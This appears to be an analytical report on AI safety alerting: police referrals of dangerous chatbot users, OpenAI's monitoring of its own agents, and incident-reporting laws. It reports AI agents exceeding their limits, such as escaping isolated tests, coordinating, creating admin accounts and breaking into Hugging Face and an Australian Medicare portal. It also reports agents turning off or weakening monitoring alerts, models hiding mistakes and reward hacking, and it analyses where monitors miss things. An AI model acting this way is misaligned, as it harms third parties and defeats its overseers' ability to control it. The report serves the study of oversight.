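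The same method could measure how many simulated attackers OpenAI's reviewers would refer to the police. OpenAI would have to cooperate, because someone would need to stop each test case before the referral was sent.

### How a lower threshold affects harmless users

All the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose 10,000 flagged users reach a developer's final reviewers in a quarter, and 20 of them would go on to commit serious violence. With a high threshold, the reviewers refer 50% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones. With a lower threshold, they refer 80% of the dangerous users and 5% of the harmless ones.

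| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 10 | 16 |
| Dangerous users missed | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 499 |
| Total referrals | 110 | 515 |
| Share of referrals that are real | 9% | 3% |

Lowering the threshold leads to police referrals for 6 more dangerous users and about 399 more harmless ones, or roughly 67 harmless users for each extra dangerous one. By the threshold rule explained earlier, the change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous user is more than about 67 times as bad as referring a harmless one.

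A referral helps prevent a mass shooting only if the police can act on it. If they can prevent the violence in one case out of ten, the developer has to refer about 665 additional harmless people for each attack prevented. The harm to those people can range from small, if police have a short, polite conversation with them at the door, to large, if they face an armed raid or weeks in custody. Better police procedures can therefore justify a lower threshold for referral.

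The police would also have nearly five times as many referrals to examine. If each takes an officer 10 hours, the work would rise from 1,100 hours to 5,150. Without more staff, the police would take longer to reach the referrals about dangerous users.

Better evidence would help more than a lower threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an image classifier to detect child sexual abuse material. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that in early tests the classifier flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. The share of flagged images that were abusive therefore roughly doubled. Progress on violence is likely to be harder because nobody can confirm from a conversation what its author will do months later, whereas a reviewer can confirm what an image shows.

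### Privacy and the case for mandatory referral

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy. He compared chatbots to email and said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their messages and report on them. He said OpenAI's high threshold sounded "quite reasonable" from what he had heard of its process. He thought the argument for reporting this particular account relied on hindsight.

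The comparison with email is only partly convincing, because OpenAI already scans conversations. For its users, mandatory referral would mainly change who learns the results. But a law could lead companies that do little scanning to do more, and people might stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot even when talking about them would help.

Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected that a vast amount of what people type could suggest some risk, and that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it, including messages from people with mental health problems. If so, a lower reporting threshold would transfer hard decisions to people who may be worse at making them. He also warned that policies made in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

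Eby argues that companies should not choose their own thresholds, especially when they face no consequences for failing to report a danger. He wants all companies in Canada to follow the same minimum threshold. Canadian privacy law does not require private companies to report troubling behavior to the police, according to Global News. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

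The Decoder, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

Eby and Marple are right that a developer's interests differ from the public's. Most of the harm from a missed attack falls on other people, while a company known for reporting its users may lose customers. A company left to itself may therefore set the threshold for reporting too high. But a law that punished only missed dangers would encourage too many reports, because a company could protect itself by reporting every doubtful case. And if a company were liable only for threats it had flagged, it could reduce its legal risk by flagging fewer.

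Reports of child sexual abuse material are a partial model for alerts about dangerous users. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. According to OpenAI's child safety report for the first half of 2025, these reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them before sending them on to law enforcement agencies. The images are illegal in themselves, so staff have to identify them but not predict anyone's behavior.

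A similar center for threats of violence could employ specialists in assessing them, which would partly answer Zajko's objection. It could also combine warnings from several companies. The Decoder reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and a center that saw this alongside her ChatGPT messages would have had a stronger case for acting. But a central collection of disturbing conversations would itself be a privacy risk, so the center would need strict limits on what it received and how long it kept the material. With those limits, a center seems better than making every developer refer more people directly to the police.

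Geist also wants companies to be more open about their standards, by law if necessary. Governments could require this before settling the dispute over referrals, because publishing criteria and total counts doesn't reveal anyone's conversations.

### British Columbia's lawsuit and privacy investigation

The victims and their families sued in a federal court in San Francisco. They chose California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, according to a law firm quoted by Energeticcity.ca (2026). After the thirty new suits in September, Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

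On September 21, the province and the local school board filed their own suit in the same court. They want OpenAI to pay for public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school, but they did not specify an amount in their complaint (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The first of their eight claims is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. This claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens.

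No court has applied that duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient and has professional training, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only a stranger's messages. *Tarasoff* also involved a specific victim. The families allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat against "real people", which would make the cases more similar if the messages support the allegation.

Another claim is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If this claim succeeds, victims will be able to hold companies to their safety promises, but some companies may respond by promising less.

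By late September, OpenAI had not answered the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge suits. It says courts in British Columbia should hear them. Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, reported on November 9 that the province wants its suit to stay in California because the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States. Those records could show who decided against a referral and why.

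The province's privacy commissioner is conducting a separate investigation. It mainly concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, including whether those replies could influence someone's behavior, rather than the decision not to call the police. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and the shooter's interactions with its products. The office opened the investigation in June because, it says, OpenAI did not comply, and in September it ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order.

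## Alerts about an AI developer's own agents

AI developers also have to watch the agents they use themselves, which write code, run experiments and take tests on company computers. The developer can stop an agent itself, without having to persuade the police to act. It also has better evidence about an agent than about a user, because it knows the agent's task and can read its actions and much of its written reasoning. But an agent works quickly and around the clock, so it can do a great deal between when a detector issues an alert and when a person reads it.

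### Monitoring coding agents at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the agents that write code for its staff. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It checks for behavior that conflicts with the user's wishes or company rules. Suspicious cases go to human reviewers, and OpenAI said the more serious ones reach a person within 30 minutes. If those 30 minutes start when the session ends, misbehavior in the first hour of a six-hour session would go unseen by reviewers for at least five hours.

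OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, plus others.

Readers can learn little about missed incidents from counts of sessions and alerts. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million sessions and issues 1,000 moderate alerts but none at the highest level. There may have been no very serious incidents, or the monitor may have missed them. If it catches half of such incidents, it has a 6% chance of missing all four when four occur. If it catches 5%, it has the same chance of missing all 54 when 54 occur. A count of zero is therefore reassuring only if someone has measured what share of serious incidents the monitor catches.

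The employees' reports provide a partial measure of how often the monitor misses problems. If they had reported 30 problems and the monitor had caught them all, its miss rate for problems of that kind would probably be below 10%. But employees notice conspicuous behavior, which a monitor is also likely to detect, so the comparison provides much less evidence about how often the monitor would miss an agent that conceals what it is doing.

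A monitor also can't flag problems in traffic it doesn't review. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks starting July 21. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses.

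### Leaving the decision to the user

A review after the session comes too late to stop an agent that works for days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes a monitor that can intervene during the session. OpenAI had suspended internal use of a model that works on its own for long periods after the model took actions that its users had not authorized. Before restoring access, the company added the monitor, which follows the whole sequence of actions because a sequence can look harmful even when each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the alert was false and the work should continue.

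The user knows best what they asked for, so they can often settle a doubtful case in seconds. But they also want the work finished, and a false alarm delays them, whereas most of the harm from a miss may fall on a colleague or another company. By the threshold rule, a user who considers only the consequences for themselves will let the agent resume too readily. Repeated false pauses would make this worse, and a confirmation prompt offers little protection when the user is sure the agent is right, as the Hawaii alert showed.

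OpenAI deliberately made the first version sensitive. It has since tuned the system to interrupt people less, and says this has not weakened the safeguards. Raising the alert threshold alone would not achieve both.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. That case is more worrying if reviewers rate what the model tried to do rather than the minor outcome, so the number of serious misses depends partly on how they define severity.

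### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents taking the test to work alone and offline, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service and reached the internet. While looking for solutions to the test, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download.

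The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
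| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the shared service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and began repairs |
| July 7 | Repairs had closed the known weaknesses | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests |
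| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | The tests continued |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | Responders investigated and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

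The on-call staff had plenty of time on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but they also had a reason to discount the alert. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so a network scan during one is weaker evidence of danger than the same scan elsewhere.

But besides the scan, the responders knew that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. Stopping the test would have wasted some computing time and delayed the results. If a breach is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold rule is to stop once the chance of a breach exceeds about 0.1%. Given the evidence on June 27, the chance seems to have been well above that, even allowing for hindsight.

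The warnings would also have been more persuasive together. Suppose the odds of a serious escape start at 1 to 1,000, and three independent signals are each ten times as likely during an escape as otherwise. Someone should put the odds at 1 to 100 after seeing one signal and at 1 to 1 after seeing all three. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the internet. More exactly, one team knew, and the people who took charge in July did not understand the significance of what it had seen.

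Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the breach by itself. On July 5, OpenAI took the service offline, removed credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The agents reached the internet again a day after the tests resumed. Responders had repaired the service without recognizing that agents in separate tests were working together to get around their limits. A pause in June would have helped only if someone had used it to discover this.

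OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary says they "should have". The summary's wording fits the June decision better.

### How OpenAI discovered the breach

The July 19 alert concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. The technical report describes this activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's detectors therefore missed the breach while it was happening and flagged the separate activity six days after the breach ended.

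Outside information linked the alert to the attack. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, according to a timeline that the programmer Willison (2026) compiled from an OpenAI conference talk. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without the alert.

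Reuters published an account based on unnamed sources before the technical report came out. The two largely agree but differ on several points.

| | Reuters' account | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the escape | Attempts from about July 9 | Internet access from July 8, after earlier cases in May |
| Discovery of the link | Staff found it in internal logs on July 18–19 | An alert on July 19 led to the link on July 20 |
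| Contact with Hugging Face | None until about July 20 | July 17 as a customer, July 20 about the agents |
| Monitoring | Not on by default for models under evaluation | OpenAI's summary confirms that its behavior monitors were off for these tests |

The disagreement about contact may be only about definition, because OpenAI's question on July 17 was about its own data. The discovery dates are harder to reconcile, although Reuters may have used the date of the first clues and OpenAI the date the link was confirmed. According to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, OpenAI said that Reuters' report contained "several inaccuracies". But OpenAI's technical report shows that the warning signs began earlier than Reuters said.

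Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI ran many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The scale of the incident makes this plausible. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* cites METR's figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 notes and messages. At 10 seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read the notes and messages.

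OpenAI took days to stop all the activity, even after it understood the problem. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the service that had carried messages. They reported shutting down all work by that family of models on July 23, then found one more version running and stopped it on July 29. Responding to an incident can therefore take much longer than stopping one test. OpenAI has since been developing tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once.

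### The layers OpenAI described in October

On October 29, OpenAI described a larger monitoring system with several filter stages. NDTV Profit gives the sequence:

- Activation probes, which are small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, screen the traffic cheaply. OpenAI sets them to a low threshold.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
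- If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events. It can read the rest of the agent's record and run code in an isolated environment.
- For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation.

A security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Separate alignment investigators look for behavior worth researching even if nobody needs to intervene. Work on the most advanced training runs and internal coding skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

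The network logs are an important addition because an agent's account of its actions may be incomplete or misleading. They serve the same purpose as the direct sensor data that helped American officers recognize the false missile warnings of 1980.

However, if four stages in a row each keep 95% of real alerts, only 81% get through all four. An agent that works for hours will be checked several times, which gives the system more chances to catch a problem, but a monitor that misclassifies the agent's behavior once may do so every time.

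OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, but this sample will include few of the dangerous sessions that the probes miss. If agents behave dangerously in 100 sessions and the probes flag 90 of them, the sample will include, on average, half of one of the 10 missed sessions, and there is a 60% chance that it will include none.

The sample is useful because it measures how well the probes work, much like the audits of dismissed alerts described earlier. It has the same weakness as those audits if the AI reviewer misses the same sessions as the probes. According to Diario TI, OpenAI uses the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI has not published its detection rates.

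False alarms also limit who gets an alert and when. Diario TI reports that OpenAI pages responders at any hour only for its most advanced training. Alerts about other work reach people only in business hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal coding. By this account, alerts about a test such as ExploitGym would arrive only in business hours. If staff leave at 6 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert sent just after they leave waits 63 hours.

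OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The models also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases they caught, so about 40% of the alerts were real. If real cases were 100 times rarer and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. OpenAI's later stages are meant to remove most false alarms before they reach a person, but they are less useful the more real alerts they also remove.

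### A live detection in September

In September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its controls.

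A person was therefore looking at the problem within about 18 minutes, compared with the 11 days between the agents' escape on July 8 and the alert on July 19. This is good evidence that the new system can work in practice, because the run was live and nobody knew in advance that the model would misbehave. But an agent that works 20 times as fast as a person can do six hours of human work in the 18 minutes before anyone looks.

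OpenAI took much longer to discover other incidents. In September, it also published six reports on agents' misbehavior. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI discovered an incident from May 15 after ten days and another from July 18 after 22 days. Both began before the expanded monitoring, so they are better evidence about the old system than the new one. Still, they show why a developer should publish the detection delay for every incident, not only the shortest one.

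### Whether the Hugging Face replay was a fair test

OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. In August, OpenAI had said that the monitoring it had by then would have paged the team more than a day before the breach.

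OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then. Both August documents say that for its reviews of past training and tests, the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognizing the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. Neither explicitly says that the same changes went into the monitors used for the replay. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the incident, and Diario TI reports that the company uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors. The replay was most likely a test on a case that the monitors' designers already knew well.

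The replay was still worth running, because a monitor that failed to flag a known incident would be of little use. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would flag the next incident, which may look different. OpenAI could learn more by replaying the incident through the version of the monitor that existed on July 8. If that version also raised an alert, the main failure was leaving the monitors off for these tests, and the later tuning mattered less.

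A stricter test would mix incidents the designers had never seen with ordinary work. The ordinary work is needed to measure the false-alarm rate, which can't be measured by replaying one incident. If the monitor had raised 200 other urgent alerts that day, responders might not have reached the right one for hours. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay, and METR and Redwood tested the version that was in use before the expansion.

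The replay also cannot show how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI believes that people would have had time to interrupt the agents, but when an alert reached its staff two weeks before the real breach, they let the test continue. The September case provides some evidence about human response as well as the software, because a person did respond quickly.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying it takes "very seriously" a decline in its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects to have much less confidence that its current methods can detect many kinds of misbehavior.

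During training, models write summaries of their work for later use, and some of these summaries instructed the model to hide mistakes. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and 0.27% for Astra. The rate may be lower because Astra behaved better or because the monitors missed more. It matters which explanation is right, because flags can inform decisions about whether to continue training, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

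When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged. If training penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed misconduct, the model might learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed this. The monitors run alongside training instead of pausing it, which saves time but means that an alert can arrive after the model has acted.

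### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclose

Anthropic publishes a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for conversations with its users rather than for its own agents. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, the company's AI model, assesses each conversation after replying. On one model, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

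These rates measure how well self-assessment agrees with the stronger classifier. If that classifier finds 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment finds none of the rest, self-assessment's true hit rate is about 62%. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harmful conversations are. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of the flags would be correct.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. It would be riskier for monitoring an agent's own misconduct, since an agent hiding something from its user has reason to leave it out of the assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes the system as passive monitoring, with other safeguards blocking harmful requests immediately.

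Google DeepMind has described activation probes that screen users' messages for requests for help with cyberattacks. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, compares them with Anthropic's probes, which examine both the message and the reply and cover chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind reported that known ways of evading safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. Both companies' probes address misuse by people, so they don't measure how quickly either company would detect its own agents misbehaving.

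Anthropic and Meta have each said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which does not describe the alerts or decisions involved. OpenAI has published a much fuller timeline, including embarrassing decisions, so its record may look worse than those of companies that have disclosed less. A fair comparison would require knowing, for each company, how much agent activity it monitors, how many alerts reach people, how long those alerts wait and how many real incidents it discovers by other means.

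### When stopping should be automatic

OpenAI said in August that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this new rule, people need a reason to continue, whereas on June 27 they would have needed a reason to stop the test.

An agent can keep working during the 30 minutes allowed for answering a critical alert, and the rule depends on someone answering. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses the alert in that time. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause the affected work immediately. OpenAI says its goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

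The threshold rule also applies to pausing an agent before a person has reviewed the alert. If the harm from a false pause and the harm from a misbehaving agent both grow steadily until a person decides, a slow reviewer increases the expected harm of either choice but doesn't change which is better. If 1% of alerts are real, an automatic pause is worthwhile when a minute of misbehavior does more than 99 times as much harm as a minute of idleness. An agent that has escaped its isolated environment and is attacking another company easily meets that condition, but one that has used a slightly wrong command probably doesn't.

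False pauses often do little harm. With 50 pauses a day and 18 minutes until a person reviews each one, agents lose a total of 15 hours of work a day, which matters little to a company that runs thousands of them. The F-16 system, by contrast, waits until nearly the last moment because taking control from a pilot can be dangerous. An agent running a test can usually wait safely, but one halfway through moving a customer's data may not be able to, so its designers need to provide a safe stopping point.

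Some harm happens too quickly for a pause to prevent. An agent can publish a private file in a second, and pausing it afterwards won't undo that, so such actions have to be checked first. OpenAI offers coding customers a mode in which another model reviews actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. The company did not use this mode in the ExploitGym tests, but in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Checking every action this way would slow all the agents down, so it makes most sense for actions that people can't reverse.

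Agents must not be able to control the system that stops them. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI found agents had weakened or turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. A pause that runs on separate computers with separate credentials is therefore much safer than one the monitored agent could change.

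When customers use OpenAI's most capable models, the company's monitoring can pause a conversation if the product supports it, but does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. The customer examines the evidence, and a business can have alerts sent to its security team. This protects privacy, but again leaves the decision with someone who may want the agent to continue.

Restarting an agent needs more caution than stopping it. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 after repairing the faults it had found, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. After a severe alert, at least two people should have to agree to a restart, including someone who doesn't depend on the agent's work. They should be able to explain both what the agent was doing and which weakness they have fixed.

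## When an internal alert must become an outside report

When an AI developer learns that its agent has broken into another organization's computer, that organization often can't fix the weakness until the developer tells it. Governments have begun to require developers to report the most serious incidents by a deadline. Their rules differ in which incidents must be reported, who receives the report, how long the developer has to submit it, and what event starts that period.

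### What the laws require

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. SB 53, as people usually call it, requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
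- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
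- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

Only the last kind can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone then died or was injured. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticize SB 53 for this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, but they quote a slightly broader definition that the law uses to protect employees who report dangers. That definition also covers thefts that lead to property damage, so the developer's own duty to report is even narrower than they describe.

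New York's RAISE Act also covers "critical safety incidents". According to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's. But New York kept a shorter deadline, which can start before the developer is certain that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours.

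The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

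A separate part of the act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply with it by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
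| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A state office in New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, in effect |
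| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | August 2, 2025, for the underlying duty |

Both American laws also require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds that such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. This rule would not cover most of the police referrals described earlier, because the incident must first meet the definition.

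The dates for Article 73 changed because the EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the code matters more to the large AI developers. The California date comes from Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

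### How the first reviewer controls the deadline

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, which usually happens only after someone on its staff has read an alert and taken it seriously. If the first reviewer dismisses a real alert, the deadline never starts.

Suppose 100 reportable incidents occur at a developer in a year. Its detectors flag 80 of them, the first reviewers forward 60 of those to the legal department, and the legal department agrees that 54 meet the definition. The developer reports all 54 on time, but the government never hears about the other 46. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 3 would bring in the 54 reports sooner but would not add any.

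New York's wording deals with part of this problem. According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer could therefore miss the deadline because its reviewer wrongly concluded that there was no incident, if the reviewer had clear enough facts. Under SB 53, the developer has a better argument that it had not yet discovered the incident.

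To enforce New York's rule, though, a regulator would need a record of the dismissed alert to learn what the reviewer saw. SB 53 makes developers keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish, but it has no similar rule for alerts. It is also unclear when a fact known to one team counts as known to the company. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, one OpenAI team knew that agents were reaching the internet.

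Even New York's rule sets no reporting deadline for evidence that nobody has read. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will therefore find more incidents that it must report than one that doesn't look. The search can also be expensive. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to look for past incidents in about 50 petabytes of data.

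SB 53 provides one indirect way to regulate the first review. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for violating it. If a developer promised in its framework that two people would review every severe alert, skipping the second review would itself be a violation. But developers choose what to promise, so this works only if they make specific commitments.

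### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account, in which the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

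Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The breach happened early on June 19 in Canberra, which was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after searching records of past training and tests. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In Canberra time, OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to tell the agency, 83 in total.

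Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) dates the discovery to August 11, which may be the same day in American time. It also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 and didn't mention the breach. This doesn't show whether he knew about it by then.

The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if the rule had applied. The dates are based on the assumptions that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12 and that each deadline is counted in calendar days from that day.

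| Rule | Report due | Days late | Did the rule cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | August 15 | 26 | No, it was not yet in force |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 | Doubtful, since the model was unreleased and the breach was outside the EU |
| SB 53, 15 days | August 27 | 14 | Probably not |
| Article 73, 15 days | August 27 | 14 | No, the model was not a high-risk system |

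Only one of the two American laws, California's SB 53, was in force, and the breach does not seem to fit any of its four categories. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no catastrophic damage. The model got around the portal's security, but there are no published reports that it deceived OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act probably would not have applied even if it had been in force, provided its definition follows California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

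If the laws had covered the breach, any of these deadlines would have expired before Altman's meeting on September 1. But a company could try to argue that the deadline period began later. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If a company could say it determined what had happened only on September 7, an email on September 10 would meet even a 72-hour deadline. New York's reasonable-belief test makes that argument much harder, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident four weeks earlier.

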